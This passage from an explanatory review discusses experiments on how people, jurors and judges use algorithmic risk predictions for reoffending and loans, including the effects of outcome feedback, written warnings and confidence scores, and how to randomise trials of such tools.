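| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | 89% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Participants who received no feedback were wrong in 40% of their predictions about violent rearrest. Missed reoffenders can account for at most 11 of those 40 percentage points, so in at least 29 of every 100 cases participants predicted a violent rearrest that did not happen. They greatly overestimated the risk even though they knew the base rate.

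People given feedback could have improved from 60% to 83% just by predicting violence less often for everybody, so the gain does not show that feedback helped them recognise who would reoffend. They still did worse than a rule that never predicts violence. Lin and colleagues left them out of the ranking analysis because their sense of the base rate shifted during the task. Feedback clearly changed their criterion for predicting violence, but its effect on their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell who would reoffend, is unknown.

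This also helps reconcile the two experiments. Lowering an estimate from 30% to 0% leaves the yes-or-no prediction unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but the Brier score gets worse. Lowering an estimate from 60% to 20% for a person at low risk improves both. Feedback can therefore correct a general tendency to overestimate risk and still worsen estimates that were already sensible, because a well-calibrated estimate has less room to improve and more room to get worse.

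In two of the four data sets, some participants read ten more facts about each person, such as their employment and substance use. The participants' accuracy and their ranking of people by risk barely improved, whereas the researchers' statistical model ranked people better with the added facts. Knowing a fact that a model lacks is evidently not enough to make a reviewer's override a good one. These participants were laypeople, though, and a probation officer may make better use of such facts. According to Scientific American, researchers who worked on the earlier study contested the finding that algorithms did better than people.

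### Warnings about the tool

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that courts may use a risk tool in sentencing only if it comes with a written warning about its limitations. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings in 2021 on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Each participant considered fifty past cases with known outcomes. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the results but does not give the size of the effects.

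The warnings changed people's risk estimates and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions. People got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer language and an added statement that the tool's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. It also did not matter whether participants made a decision before they saw the prediction.

A threshold could explain why a warning changes estimates but not decisions. If somebody refuses bail whenever they estimate the risk at above 50%, and the warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%, they still refuse. An organisation that measured only reviewers' estimates or opinions would conclude that the warning had worked.

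When participants also received outcome feedback and money for correct answers, the effect was small and uncertain. Adding strong graphical warnings made it statistically significant but harmful, because people followed the advice less, particularly when it was closer to the truth. In the debugging exercise for hotel reviews, people similarly rejected more good advice without catching more errors.

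*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which people responded little to feedback of any kind. In it, 103 people on Prolific predicted whether each of 50 defendants would reoffend, before and after seeing a prediction from a program with a stated accuracy of 68%. When their first prediction differed from the program's, participants switched to the program's answer only 23% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

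Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that predictions of no reoffending had a stronger effect than predictions of reoffending, because more people changed their answers to match them. But people initially disagreed with predictions of no reoffending in 1,149 cases, and with predictions of reoffending in only 309. The published counts imply that people changed their answers to match the prediction in about a fifth of the first group and at least a quarter of the second. Measured as a share of disagreements, predictions of reoffending therefore had the stronger effect.

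In a second study, people learned the outcome after each case, and some saw mostly good or mostly bad advice at the start. The researchers detected no effect on how often people changed their answers, but each version had only 20 participants, so the study rules out little beyond a very large effect of feedback. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, as assumed earlier, a comparison of 20 people with the original 103 could reliably detect a rise in switching from 23% only if it reached almost 40%.

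In a third study, money for correct predictions did not make people more responsive to the advice, but money for following it did.

### Which findings carry over

The table compares the main findings from other tasks with the evidence on defendants and borrowers.

| Finding from another task | Evidence on defendants and borrowers |
|---|---|
| A stated accuracy of 90% or more makes people follow a model more often (speed dating, 2019) | Stating 75% made no detectable difference for loans, and a warning about low accuracy did not change bail decisions. Neither experiment tried a high figure. |
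| People follow predictions with high confidence scores more often (incomes, 2020) | Green and Chen and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not show a separate score. |
| Outcome feedback increases reliance on a good model (speed dating, 2024) | People matched the model less often in Green and Chen's experiment. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues detected no change. |
| A summary comparing the model with the reviewer increases reliance on a better model (speed dating, 2019) | These experiments gave outcomes case by case and did not test a summary of this kind. |
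| People can learn a simple pattern in a model's errors (assembly-line game, 2019) | These experiments did not tell people where the model was weak. |

A confidence score measures how far a risk estimate is from 50%, which can mislead when the decision threshold is elsewhere. For example, a 30% risk estimate has a confidence score of 0.70, which sounds fairly safe, but the estimate is very close to a supervision threshold of one third. A screen for risk decisions should therefore show how far the estimate is from the threshold.

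### Judges and other professionals

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that crowdworkers in these experiments make predictions, not decisions. A judge who releases someone may have to answer for it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations making mistakes less damaging to judges, who can share the blame.

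If that is right, a judge may follow a model more often without believing it any more than before. This would fit the third study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people followed the advice more often when rewarded for following it, but not when rewarded for accuracy. Information about accuracy might then affect judges less than it affects online workers, or affect them for a different reason, because a low stated accuracy could make the model a poorer excuse. Albright's study did not test this, because it compared cases with and without a recommendation and did not vary what judges knew about accuracy.

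Green and Chen cite research from Kentucky and Virginia in which judges often overrode risk tools that recommended release, and relied on the tools less over time. Those judges could have been reacting to errors, to the one-sided outcomes that reach a court, or to public pressure. Court records alone cannot separate these explanations. Experiments on clinicians do not necessarily help either. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, varied when radiologists saw the model's output but did not show them different accuracy figures.

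A court or agency could run its own trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a method in which a judge receives the risk score in randomly chosen cases. The method assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Green and Chen's results give reason to doubt this assumption. People who saw the model's estimate only after making their own became better at estimating unaided. Their initial estimates for defendants scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model. Seeing the model's estimate raised their score to 0.782.

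A trial that gave the same people some cases with a score and some without would have measured the rise from 0.772 to 0.782 but missed the larger rise before it. For borrowers, it would have found only a quarter of the total improvement. Trials of accuracy figures or outcome feedback have the same problem, because reviewers carry what they learn in one case into the next.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions from those that randomise decision-makers or whole groups of them. When reviewers remember the information they are shown, randomising reviewers is safer than randomising decisions, and randomising whole offices is safer still if colleagues talk to each other. But it takes many more people. An agency with few reviewers could introduce the new display to them at different, randomly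 chosen dates, and compare those who have it with those still waiting.
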